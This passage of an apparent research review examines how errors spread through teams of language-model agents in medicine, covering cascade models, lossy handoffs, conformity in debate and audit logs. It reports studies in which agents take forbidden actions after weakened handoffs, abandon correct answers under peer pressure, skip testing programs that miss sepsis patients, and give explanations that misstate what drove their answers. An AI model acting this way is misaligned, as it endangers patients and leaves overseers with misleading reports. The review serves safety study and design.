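Xie and colleagues report that their equation closely matches the observed curves, but this match supports the equation less strongly than it seems to. To estimate β and δ, they replaced the false claim with a random, meaningless codeword and counted an agent as a carrier if its output contained that exact codeword. This measures copying, which can happen without adoption, as when Rodrigues's agents copied a false destination many times without adopting it. Each run also lasted only five rounds, so the researchers fitted two parameters to only four points on a curve.

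A further doubt is that the estimates of β vary with how the team is connected. In the model, β describes how susceptible the agents are, while A describes the connections. The estimates of β were 0.37 in the fully connected team, 0.67 in the star and 0.92 in the chain. An agent receives four messages in the fully connected team but only one in the chain. One explanation is that four messages with the same content persuade less than four separate attempts would, so the fit has to lower the effect of each message.

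#### Agents that think alike

The product formula assumes the carriers' attempts are independent. Suppose three copies of one model each send a fourth copy a diagnosis of pneumonia, all with the same reason. If the fourth has rejected that reason once, it will probably reject it again. In the extreme case, the chance of adoption with three carriers stays at 0.37 instead of rising to 0.75. The formula can also underestimate the chance of adoption if agreement among the carriers is itself persuasive.

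The recipients are also alike, so a message that convinces one is likely to convince the others. The equation gives only averages, and 37% could mean that about a third of the agents adopt the claim in every case, or that all of them adopt it in about a third of cases. The second pattern is more dangerous for patients because no agent is left to object.

*Toward Vibe Medicine* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents VIBEMed, in which one agent lists possible diagnoses, another plans treatment, and a third turns past cases into lessons for the system. All three run on the same model with different role prompts. If that model tends to confuse two diseases, the treatment agent may not notice when the diagnostic agent makes that mistake.

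A shared input creates the same problem. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into the material for questions about Wikipedia articles and tested six ways of connecting agents. Accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when one agent received the error, and by 16 to 27 points when every agent that used the shared input received it. Teams running on the largest of the three models lost 21 to 33 points, although that model was the most accurate without the errors. One fully connected team on a smaller model went from 38% to 8%. A calculation that treats the agents as separate safeguards would leave out most of this loss.

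#### Agents that disagree

In Xie and colleagues' equation, a colleague that holds the false claim raises the recipient's chance of adopting it, but no colleague can lower that chance. An agent that has read the scan correctly and objects has the same effect as one that stays silent. The equation represents all correction with δ, which is the same for every agent and does not depend on what the others write.

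Real messages can correct the receiving agent's answer or make it wrong. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a single handoff with five receiving models and five sets of questions, covering database queries and reading comprehension. The receiver had its own evidence, and the researchers compared its answers with and without the sender's message. Of the 2,667 cases in which the receiver answered correctly alone, it answered wrongly with the message in 297, or 11.1%. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and question set. The 2,667 cases include some in which the sender was also right, so the rate is probably higher when the sender is wrong.

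In 77 of the 82 changes examined, the receiver switched to the sender's exact wrong answer, so the receivers were not simply becoming confused. Giving the receiver a second attempt without a message caused far fewer changes than giving it one with a message (2 against 17 in one comparison). Neither labelling the message as unverified nor adding an instruction to put the evidence first made a clear difference. Letting the receiver answer before it got the message did not protect it either.

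Yet blocking all messages would be a mistake, because removing the message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points on questions that the sender had right. Messages helped receivers much more when they had no evidence of their own, which suggests that β depends heavily on what the receiver can check. According to the published algorithm, expert agents in MedAgents vote without the case in their input, so they have little basis for rejecting a plausible error.

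Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, account for disagreement between agents when estimating each agent's risk of error. For each message, their method learns two effects on the recipient's risk, one for when the sender is right and one for when the sender is wrong. It weights these effects by the sender's estimated risk and adds the result to an estimate based on the recipient alone. Because the effects can be negative, a recipient that rejects a wrong message can end up with a lower risk. The method works on finished runs because it needs the recipient's reply to determine how the recipient used the message.

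The objection to one-directional models, in which a sender's error can only raise the recipient's risk, is sound, but allowing for correction made errors only slightly easier to predict in tests on medical questions. On MedQA, with the largest model tested (four billion parameters), the method that allows for correction ranked a wrong final answer as riskier than a right one 69–79% of the time, depending on the team's structure and the uncertainty measure. An older, one-directional method did so 68–78% of the time.

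#### Chains without a loop

The growth condition, βρ(A) > δ, makes the wrong prediction for a one-way chain. Xie and colleagues' appendix defines their chain as five agents, each of which passes its output only to the next. Nothing can circulate in such a network, so ρ(A) is exactly zero. The fitted δ is 0.005, so the condition is not met and predicts that an error will not grow. Yet 92% of the agents carried the codeword at the end of the runs.

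The contradiction arises because the condition measures whether a claim would keep multiplying if the rounds went on indefinitely, which can happen only if the agents form a loop. A chain of five agents has only four handoffs, and an error needs to survive each of them just once to reach the last agent. With the fitted β of 0.92, the probability that it does so on the first attempt is 0.92⁴, or 72%, and later rounds give it more chances. The first agent's error can therefore make a treatment plan wrong even when the condition indicates no danger. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio βρ(A)/δ as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

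In some sequences, later agents receive more than the previous agent's output. In the design that *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) analyses, each agent receives the original prompt and all the earlier outputs. This network has no loop either, but its fifth agent may face four carriers at once. With a β of 0.37, it would then have an 84% chance of adopting the claim. However, it can also check the claim against the original case, which an agent at the end of a strict chain cannot do.

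Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up an error's effects along all the paths it can take. They treat each call to an agent as a separate point in the network, so even a discussion of several rounds runs in one direction. For each agent, they estimate how strongly an error in its input changes its output. They then multiply these strengths along each path from the source to the final answer and add the results.

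Suppose a radiology agent's error affects the coordinator directly with strength 0.3. It also affects the surgical agent with strength 0.5, and the surgical agent affects the coordinator with strength 0.4. The total effect on the coordinator is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5. The number of paths is finite, so the sum is finite without any condition on how effects grow.

The method ranked the test conditions by susceptibility in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 between prediction and measurement. It predicted the size of the final change much less accurately, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than simpler methods. It could help a developer choose between two team structures, but not predict how often either will fail.

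### What a handoff does to the content

The models above describe a claim that passes unchanged from agent to agent. In practice, agents shorten and reword what they receive, which can create an error even when the first agent was right.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 records of failures in multi-agent systems outside medicine, using the message between two agents as the unit of analysis. Several annotators sorted the errors into four types and agreed well (kappa 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). The last column of the table adds invented clinical equivalents.

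| Type of error | Share | What goes wrong | Clinical equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption | 36.8% | A wrong fact or value passes on as true | "No bleeding on CT", when there is bleeding |
| Data gap | 29.1% | A condition, unit or exception is missing | A drug dose without "reduce in kidney failure" |
| Referential drift | 27.3% | A name or pronoun comes to mean something else | "The lesion" refers to the liver, then to the kidney |
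| Capability gap | 6.8% | The task goes to an agent unsuited to it | A dosing question goes to the pathology agent |

The shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of errors, not how often a handoff fails. Data gaps and referential drift together make up 56.4% of the errors. In these cases, the sender may have known the right answer, and the error comes from what the message omits or leaves unclear.

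Omissions are hard to explain as one agent adopting another's false claim. If a summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy, no agent has stated anything false, so there is no false claim to trace. The false belief appears only when a later agent assumes that the patient has no allergies.

Lin and colleagues' remedy, AgentAsk, is a small model that monitors each handoff and asks a brief question when something seems missing or ambiguous. It raised accuracy on five benchmarks by at most 4.69%. That gain is modest if most failures begin at handoffs, but a question helps only when AgentAsk detects the problem and the other agent can resolve it.

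An omission could keep a safety rule in VIBEMed from working. The system's treatment agent has a rule that blocks bevacizumab, a cancer drug, for patients who have recently coughed up blood, because of the risk of serious bleeding. If the agent relied on a summary that reduced this history to "cough", it would apply the rule correctly and still recommend the drug. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, warns that coordinating agents leave unusual details out of their summaries and that later agents treat those summaries as authoritative. The review collects concerns from the literature and does not measure how often this happens.

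A handoff can also keep a fact but drop the instruction attached to it. An anaesthetic agent may write "do not operate until the clotting test is back", and the coordinator may summarise this as "patient takes warfarin; clotting to be checked". The summary still mentions the risk, but it no longer makes the operation conditional on the test result.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this kind of loss with invented office tasks, such as sending a document that still needs a security review. In all 1,296 trials, a reviewing agent identified the missing approval. Another agent then wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action without access to the full policy. When the handoff carried the requirement over directly, the requirement survived every time, and the third agent never took a forbidden action.

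Other handoffs badly weakened the approval requirement. When the writer left the approval for someone further along to settle, 76.7% of handoffs no longer presented it as a requirement, and the third agent took a forbidden action in 60.8% of trials. When the content was shortened over several simulated rounds, 97.2% of handoffs lost the requirement, but the third agent took a forbidden action in only 31.9% of trials. Shortening that kept a fixed set of fields weakened the requirement in only 27.8% of handoffs and led to no forbidden actions.

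The researchers designed these handoffs to test the requirement under pressure, so the percentages do not estimate everyday failure rates. They also told the third agent to obey an explicit block but proceed despite a caveat, so its decision depended on the wording. A medical agent without that instruction might be more cautious. The tests still show that a correct finding by one agent offers little protection if the next agent rewrites it as advice.

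To restore the lost content, Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and added four items: that the action must stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The third agent then recognised the block in 99.2% of trials instead of 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The instruction to stop mattered most. Without it, recognition reached only 40.6%, but it stayed above 90% when any one of the other items was left out. For the patient on warfarin, the summary would have to state that surgery must wait, that the clotting result is missing, who can clear the patient, and how to manage the patient until then.

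The researchers also prevented most forbidden actions without repairing the damaged handoffs. They told the third agent to check for authorisation before acting, and forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs still lacked the requirement. In a hospital, a final check like this might stop an operation, but the faulty summary would remain in the record for the next agent that uses it.

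## How discussion makes agreement less informative

Agents in a team can all agree because they are right or because they have all adopted the same false claim. Agreement helps a clinician tell these cases apart only if it is more common when the answer is right. This is usually true when agents answer separately, because their mistakes tend to differ. Discussion can weaken this link between agreement and accuracy, and in 1992 economists described one way this happens.

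### The classic cascade

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Before any tips, restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person with the only tip for A chooses first and goes there. The second person can infer that tip, which cancels out her own, so she goes by the 51% and also chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 end up in A, although the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

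*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyses a version that is easy to calculate. In medical terms, doctors decide one after another whether a patient has a disease, starting from a 50% chance that the patient does. Each doctor has a private test result that is right 70% of the time, and knows the earlier doctors' answers but not their test results.

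The first doctor answers according to her test result. If the second doctor's result agrees with her answer, he gives the same one. If it conflicts, the two results cancel out, and under Banerjee's rule for ties he follows his own. The third doctor can therefore infer both results from the first two answers. If those answers agree, she has two results for that answer and at most one against it, so she gives it whatever her own test shows. The fourth doctor learns nothing from her answer, so he is in the same position and repeats it too, as does everyone after him. If the first two answers differ, they cancel out and the third doctor is in the same position as the first.

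A pair of doctors is right together with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and wrong together with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they split, which only restarts the process. The probability that the eventual cascade is wrong is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16

The risk of a wrong cascade stays at 16% however many doctors join the queue. If nine doctors vote separately, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time, and the error keeps falling as more doctors vote. Even an endless queue is only about as accurate as the majority of five separate votes. The risk of a wrong cascade rises to about 25% if undecided people toss a coin, as they do in Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, because each answer is then weaker evidence of the result behind it.

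The contrast is much greater when everyone agrees. When nine doctors all give the same answer, they are wrong about 0.05% of the time if they voted separately but 16% of the time if they answered in turn, because the last seven answers then follow automatically from the first two.

Each doctor in this example makes the best guess available to her, but those who come later can no longer learn anything from her answer. Banerjee shows that a group may do better if the first few people cannot observe one another's choices. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, cite a real medical cascade in which patients on a transplant waiting list refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them had refused them.

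### How simulated teams differ

In most simulated teams, including MedAgents, ColaCare and ReConcile, the agents first analyse the case in parallel rather than in turn, so the team begins with a separate judgement from each agent. A majority vote at that point could use all of these judgements. A cascade can start only when the agents exchange views and revise their own.

The calculation above also assumes that the test results are independent. The agents share a record and often a model, so even their separate votes are weaker evidence than independent results would be.

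Another difference, that agents exchange reasons as well as answers, should favour the teams. In the economists' model, a run of wrong choices eventually reverses if people can see the earlier private signals, because contrary evidence keeps accumulating. An agent that writes "the blood pressure differs between the arms" shares its evidence even if it votes with the majority, but this helps only if the other agents use that evidence.

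### Votes before and after a shared report

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, three agents vote, read a shared report and vote again, which takes nine model calls per question. The first call names the specialist roles, the next three produce the analyses and first votes, and the fifth condenses these into a report of three to five sentences. Three more calls produce the second votes, with each agent given the question, the report and only the opening of its own analysis. The last call picks the team's answer.

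They ran this procedure with three models on 1,272 MedQA questions and 2,000 questions from VM14K, a Vietnamese set. The table gives the MedQA results before and after the agents read the report.

| Model | Unanimous votes (%) | Unanimous votes that were right (%) | Unanimous and wrong, of all questions (%) | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2 → 96.8 | 89.9 → 84.5 | 8.2 → 15.0 | 69.2 → 54.3 |
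| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.3 → 96.1 | 94.0 → 92.0 | 5.4 → 7.7 | 67.8 → 57.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 → 83.7 | 79.9 → 70.9 | 11.2 → 24.3 | 66.9 → 57.2 |

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. Here, it is the chance that the agents agreed less on a randomly chosen question the team got wrong than on a randomly chosen question it got right, with a tie counting as half. On the scale used here, 100 means perfect separation and 50 is no better than chance. Across both question sets, the AUROC of agreement fell from 62–69 before the report to 54–57 after it.

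For Qwen3-32B on MedQA, agreement became less informative because unanimity rose much more on the questions the team got wrong than on those it got right. The first votes were unanimous on about 88% of the questions that the team finally got right and about 49% of those it got wrong. After the report, the agents were unanimous on about 98% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, which reduced the gap to 8 points. If one considers only whether a vote was unanimous, the AUROC is 50 plus half the gap, so it fell from about 69 to 54.

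This loss matters for *deferral*, which means passing doubtful cases to a clinician. Suppose the team must answer 800 of every 1,000 questions and defer the 200 with the least agreement. With Qwen3-32B on MedQA, about 82 of the 800 answers are wrong if agreement is measured in the first votes. If it is measured in the final votes, about 124 are wrong, only slightly fewer than the 134 expected if the 200 questions were deferred at random.

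A final vote can be unanimous because the agents agreed from the start or because they came to agree during discussion. On MedQA, unanimous final answers were right in 81–94% of cases when the first votes were also unanimous, but in only 58–63% when the first votes had split two to one. Questions that split the agents are harder, so discussion does not account for all of the lower accuracy. But a clinician who receives only the final tally cannot tell whether the agents initially disagreed.

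Discussion also did little to settle the disputed questions correctly. On the MedQA questions where Qwen3-32B agents first disagreed, the majority of the first votes was right 60.5% of the time, and the final answer was right 57.1% of the time. At least one agent had started with the right answer on 88.2% of these questions, so the agents could have answered many more of them correctly.

### Why the final votes say so little

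When almost every vote is unanimous, most questions have the same level of agreement and can't be ranked by it. The AUROC might therefore have fallen regardless of how the agents came to agree. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a simulation. For questions whose first votes had split two to one, they regenerated the second votes 200 times under each of three rules for the lone dissenter. They left the votes on all other questions unchanged.

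| Rule for a lone dissenter | AUROC after discussion |
|---|---|
| Switches as often as in the real runs, which depends slightly on whether it is right | 55.0–58.0 |
| Switches equally often whether right or wrong | 54.4–56.9 |
| Switches only if wrong | 61.0–68.1 |

When only wrong dissenters switched, the agents became unanimous about as often as under the other rules, yet their agreement remained nearly as informative as before the discussion. Agreement therefore becomes less informative because dissenters switch almost regardless of whether they are right, not just because the agents converge. The switching rates given earlier show this pattern.

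The simulation does not show why the agents gave way, but they could have done so without reasoning badly. When the Qwen3-32B agents split two to one on MedQA questions, the majority was right 60.5% of the time and the dissenter about 28%. A dissenter that knew only that it was outnumbered two to one would do best to switch, just as the third doctor in the queue does best to follow the first two. In both cases, each individual's sensible choice makes the group's agreement less useful to anyone relying on it.

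### Different models, and no summary

One remedy is to build the team from different models, which should share fewer mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues gave the three roles to Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B and ran this mixed team on the Vietnamese questions. Its first votes were unanimous on 39.6% of questions, compared with 72.3% for three copies of Qwen3-32B. When the first votes were unanimous, the mixed team was right 86.3% of the time and the Qwen3-32B team 79.8%.

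The report removed most of this advantage. Afterwards, the mixed team was unanimous on 78.9% of questions, but its unanimous answers were correct only 73.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the three copies. The AUROC fell from 68.1 to 57.4. Most of the added agreement came from the smallest model, whose accuracy rose from 47.5% to 63.1% while that of the other two barely changed. The smallest model improved by following the stronger models, so its vote then added little independent evidence.

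Another possible cause is the coordinator's report, which tells each agent where the others agree. A second variant gave each agent the full analyses instead of the report. The AUROC still fell, from 63.3 to 55.3, and correct dissenters still switched in about two thirds of cases. A better summary alone would therefore probably not solve the problem.

Agents also conform when they have no roles and no coordinator. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of a small model debated mathematics and science questions over three rounds. Agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Conformity was high even when each agent received only two other agents' answers. In the worst case, the share of questions for which at least one agent had produced the right answer was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share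 the final vote got right.

Agents might change their answers simply because they are asked to think again. Bertalanič and Fortuna, unlike Nguyen and colleagues, therefore also had the same models revise their own answers without seeing anyone else's. Revising alone was at least as accurate as debate, which used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones may benefit more from debate.

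### Deferring on the first votes

Nguyen and colleagues advise developers to record the votes cast before any discussion and base deferral on them. This needs no extra calls to the model. It follows the same principle as the Delphi method, a way of consulting experts that collects each person's judgement separately before giving any feedback.

Another proposal is to hold the discussion only when it might matter. In one version, the system stops if the first three votes agree and otherwise completes the consultation. This averaged 4.5 to 7.0 model calls instead of nine, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure's. In another version, the model first answers five times separately, and the specialists confer only if fewer than four of the answers agree. On MedQA, this was 1.2 to 4.2 points more accurate than always consulting, but no more accurate than taking the most common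 of the five answers without any consultation.

Whether any agent changed its vote was also informative, with an AUROC of 64–67 on MedQA. A developer could therefore usefully flag unanimous results in which an agent changed its vote.

None of these signals is strong. With an AUROC of 62–69, first-vote agreement often fails to rank a wrong answer below a right one. The study covered only multiple-choice questions and a single round of discussion. The effect had the same direction for every model tested and in both languages, but its size in a current frontier model is unknown.

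### When the first votes are unanimous and wrong

Checking the agents' first votes cannot reveal a mistake that they all made separately. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often this happens in a system that samples eight answers from one model. If the answers differ, the system retrieves medical documents and asks the model again, until all eight answers agree or it reaches the limit of eight rounds.

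With Qwen3-8B on MedQA, the first eight answers were unanimous on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous first answers were wrong. Counting votes cannot reveal these common-cause errors.

The same study supports using first votes where they do differ. On MedQA, first-round agreement had an AUROC of 68, compared with 51 for final agreement. The second figure is low partly because the system stops at unanimity, so every question that reaches it gets the same score. But late agreement was also less reliable. The error rate rose from 13.4% when the answers agreed at once to 58.2% when agreement came in the fourth round. Part of the convergence comes from the prompt for later rounds, which includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", meaning with less uncertainty.

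To test a unanimous first vote, Wang and colleagues search for documents that support a different answer and ask the question again with those documents included. Across three question sets, the majority moved away from a wrong consensus in 14.0–26.5% of cases and from a correct one in 3.3–5.5%. The supporting documents seem to cause the change. An instruction to consider the opposing case without any documents overturned none of the 746 MedQA votes, and irrelevant documents overturned only 1% of the wrong ones.

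A changed vote is a reason to defer the question, but not to accept the new answer. When the documents came with a neutral instruction, they overturned 12.0% of the wrong votes on MedQA and 3.6% of the correct ones. Correct votes were far more common, so about 12 wrong answers and 23 right ones were overturned. The other 88 wrong answers did not change, so Wang and colleagues also check whether the eight written explanations support one another. In their trials, the combined rule answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, and deferred the rest.

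### Repeating the first view

Vote counts show that agents converge, but not whether they re-examine the case. Zhu and colleagues had their auditor look for agents that repeat initial views during discussion instead of returning to the evidence. The auditor found such repetition in 98.42% of cases and 86.89% of individual checks. It occurred in 100% of MedAgents cases and 99.96% of ColaCare cases, and the rate exceeded 94% for every model.

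An agent that has read the record correctly and receives no good objection should give the same answer again, so repetition alone is not an error. Repetition is also too common to separate good discussions from bad ones. Only 1.58% of cases were free of it, so nearly all the correct answers must have come from discussions that contained it. However, the finding does show that later statements rarely add evidence, so a clinician who reads the same opinion in three successive rounds has usually learned no more than from reading it once.

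One example concerns a study comparing ultrasound with anatomical landmarks for guiding a procedure on the jugular vein. The two methods did equally well in 188 patients whose vein visibly widened as they breathed, and ultrasound was better only in the other 52. The right answer to the study's overall question was "maybe", but the team's first discussion treated the benefit in the smaller group as the answer. A radiology agent that was supposed to review this reasoning kept repeating the same contrast and never mentioned that the larger group had shown no difference.

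In another case, a reviewing agent contributed new points to a discussion about placing breathing tubes in patients aboard a helicopter. It pointed out that 30 attempts might be too few to dismiss two tubes that had gone into the oesophagus, and asked whether the study had measured anything besides successful placement. Its review would have been useful even if it had agreed with the team's answer, because it checked the conclusion against the study. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to count a later agent's agreement as a second opinion only if the agent has gone back to the source and contributed something new.

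### Silent agreement and the Catfish Agent

Some teams barely discuss the case. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, use the term *silent agreement* for agents that settle on a diagnosis without debating it or considering alternatives. They examined hard questions from MedQA and PubMedQA and concluded that silent agreement is a dominant type of failure, because most wrong answers followed it. But silent agreement occurred in most of the discussions, so its share among wrong answers needs to be compared with its share among all questions.

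| System | Dataset | Silent, of all questions (%) | Silent, of wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgents | MedQA | 64.0 | 61.9 |
| MedAgents | PubMedQA | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| MDAgents | MedQA | 61.0 | 68.1 |
| MDAgents | PubMedQA | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| With the Catfish Agent | MedQA | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| With the Catfish Agent | PubMedQA | 11.0 | 14.3 |

If silence made errors more likely, it would be more common among wrong answers than among all questions. For MedAgents on MedQA, it was slightly less common among wrong answers (61.9%, against 64.0% of all questions), which means that silent discussions ended in a wrong answer about 9% less often than other discussions. The clearest evidence that silence makes errors more likely comes from MDAgents on MedQA, where silent discussions ended in a wrong answer about 36% more often. The paper reports a statistically significant association for both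 systems, but its chi-squared test does not show whether silence is associated with more errors or fewer.

Even a consistent association between silence and errors would not show that silence causes errors. Agents that share a misconception have no reason to argue about it, so the misconception could cause both the silence and the wrong answer. Making these agents talk would not necessarily correct them.

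The researchers' remedy is the *Catfish Agent*, an extra agent instructed to disagree. It is named after a story that sardines in a tank live longer if a catfish keeps them moving. In simple cases, the agent reviews the moderator's diagnosis and comments if it finds a gap. In harder ones, it joins the specialists with a role of its own and watches for weak arguments or overlooked diagnoses. Its tone ranges from a gentle question to a direct challenge, depending on how quickly the others are converging. In the hardest cases, it can choose its own specialty and move between teams.

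With this agent, silent discussions fell to 17% on MedQA and 11% on PubMedQA. A drop was almost guaranteed, since the agent's job is to break the silence. The more interesting result is the system's accuracy, which averaged about 45% over nine sets of hard questions, compared with 28% when the same model, o3-mini, answered alone.

The choice of questions probably contributed to the gain from dissent. GPT-4o scored 9% on the hard PubMedQA questions, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. When a model's first answer is usually wrong, pushing agents away from it is more likely to help than to hurt. The same pressure could lower accuracy on ordinary exam questions, where the first answer is usually right. The system also makes many more model calls than a single answer requires, so the gain can't be attributed to dissent alone.

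### Teams that check less

Agents can also agree because each leaves the checking to someone else. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found this in teams of Claude models that built software. In one task, which was medical but not a consultation, the agents had to write a program that reads intensive-care records and decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching sepsis and a limit on costs, and no program could meet both.

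In the team version, a manager agent divided the work among eight programming agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis patients caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than when one agent did all the work. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a more capable model does not reliably make a team worse or better.

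The researchers attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to act less when others could act instead. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a repair, the difference fell by 84%, to 4 points.

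That analysis is correlational, and the model that labelled the agents' behaviour was given each run's outcome before the transcripts. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the outcome may still have influenced its labels. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Extra review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowing it to change any part worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined this with a written safety specification from the manager.

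A simulated medical team divides its work in a similar way. A cardiology agent may approve a joint report assuming that the nephrology agent has checked the kidney function, while the nephrology agent assumes that the coordinator has. Their approvals look like three checks, but no agent has checked the kidney function. Nobody has tested the remedy in a simulated consultation, but the equivalent would be an agent that compares the joint answer with the whole record and has the authority to reopen the case.

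## Why causes are hard to trace and what a log must record

To learn why a simulated team gave a wrong answer, an investigator has to trace the final report back to the message where the error began. Researchers can often do this because they planted the error themselves or saved every message. A hospital has only what its system recorded, and even a long transcript can leave the cause unclear.

### What hides the cause

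Most tests of these teams score only the final answer. If a team recommends the wrong treatment for chest pain, the score shows that something went wrong, but not in which of perhaps twenty model calls. A correct answer can also hide an error. For example, a radiology agent might report a broken left wrist when the X-ray shows that the right wrist is broken. If the question asks only for the treatment, the team still gets full marks for answering "plaster cast".

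Searching the transcript for a false claim often fails because agents reword what they receive. A radiology agent may write that a lung artery contains "a small filling defect, possibly an artefact". The respiratory agent then calls this "a probable small embolus", and the coordinator's summary says "pulmonary embolism confirmed". A search for that last phrase would find only the summary, although the claim began two messages earlier and became more certain at each step.

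Summaries also tend to drop their sources. If a coordinator writes "kidney function is normal", the statement may rest on this morning's blood test, last year's discharge letter or an agent's assumption. Once four agents have repeated it, the claim seems to have four sources when it has one or none. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that current systems provide no reliable way to trace what evidence a claim rests on or what made an agent change its position. They propose recording each change of position with its evidence and the source of that evidence.

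A wrong answer can have two causes, each sufficient alone. Suppose a team prescribes a full dose of a drug to a patient with failing kidneys. The nephrology agent misread the kidney test as normal, and the pharmacy agent relied on an old guideline that doesn't mention a lower dose. Correcting only one error wouldn't change the dose, because the team would still either follow the old guideline or believe the kidneys are healthy. An investigator who checks whether removing each error by itself would have made the dose right will therefore conclude, wrongly, that neither error was a cause.

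Running the case again may not reproduce the failure, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, measured this variation while testing MedLog, a proposed standard for recording every use of a medical AI model. At a San Diego hospital, a language model answered questions about patients' records for a report on sepsis care. Repeated answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but answers about whether the patient had already left the hospital were inconsistent for 36.6% of patients. If each call in a nine-call consultation independently had a 95.4% chance of matching, a second run would match the first at every call only about 65% of the time. A rerun that comes out right after a correction may therefore have succeeded by chance.

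An agent's explanation is generated text, and it may leave out whatever decided the answer. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for the transcripts of language-model agents in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. For example, an agent may write that a CT scan rules out a clot when it would have said the same without the scan, because two other agents had already voted against a clot. Removing a finding and asking again can show whether the answer depended on it. When Bao and colleagues removed the results for lipase and amylase, two blood tests for pancreatitis, their system's accuracy in patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports made no difference, so an explanation that credited imaging would have been misleading.

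Sometimes nobody learns that the answer was wrong. A patient sent home with a diagnosis of muscle strain may have a heart attack in another city, where the hospital has no access to the team's log. Another patient takes antibiotics for pneumonia and recovers, and nobody finds out that the infection was viral. The system's advice can also affect how much evidence is collected. In a Swiss intensive care unit that used MedLog, a model warned staff of failing circulation. Staff tested the patient's lactate within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen control periods. The alarms may have prompted the tests, or staff may have noticed the same deterioration themselves. Either way, if the model misses a patient's failing circulation, there may be fewer test results that could reveal the mistake.

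### What one entry needs

An investigator needs the exact text that each agent received and produced to follow a claim through its rewordings. A description of the intended input is not enough, because software may shorten a long record to fit the model's context. Each claim in the output also needs a pointer to its source, such as a test result, a document or another agent's message.

A fair rerun requires the exact versions of the model and prompt, and settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how much the answers vary. The log should also keep any documents the agent retrieved and any results its tools returned, as they were at the time, because a hospital may later revise a guideline or correct a laboratory value. The agent's votes before and after the exchange show whether it changed its answer. A record of human edits makes it possible to tell the team's mistakes from those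 of the clinician who used its report.

A log should also record the time of each measurement. In the Swiss pilot, Noori and colleagues found that among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last laboratory measurement grew from under 2 hours to over 22. Clinicians might take the fall as a sign of improvement, when it reflected old data. Tests during the model's development had found only a minor effect because they excluded periods when blood results were missing.

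The table shows an invented entry for one agent's second vote on whether an operation can go ahead. The patient takes warfarin.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Event 8 of run 412; its input includes event 7 (the coordinator's summary) |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Agent and task | Anaesthetic agent, vote after the exchange |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version; prompt version 14 |
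| Settings | Temperature 0.3; at most 800 tokens of output |
| Exact input | Full text saved: role prompt, question, event 7. No medication list |
| Retrieved documents | Hospital guideline on surgery and blood thinners, version of May 2026 |
| Tool results | Laboratory search at 10:41: no clotting test in the past 30 days |
| Output | "Approve. The patient takes no blood thinner, so no clotting test is needed." |
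| Sources of claims | "Takes no blood thinner": inferred from event 7, not checked against the record |
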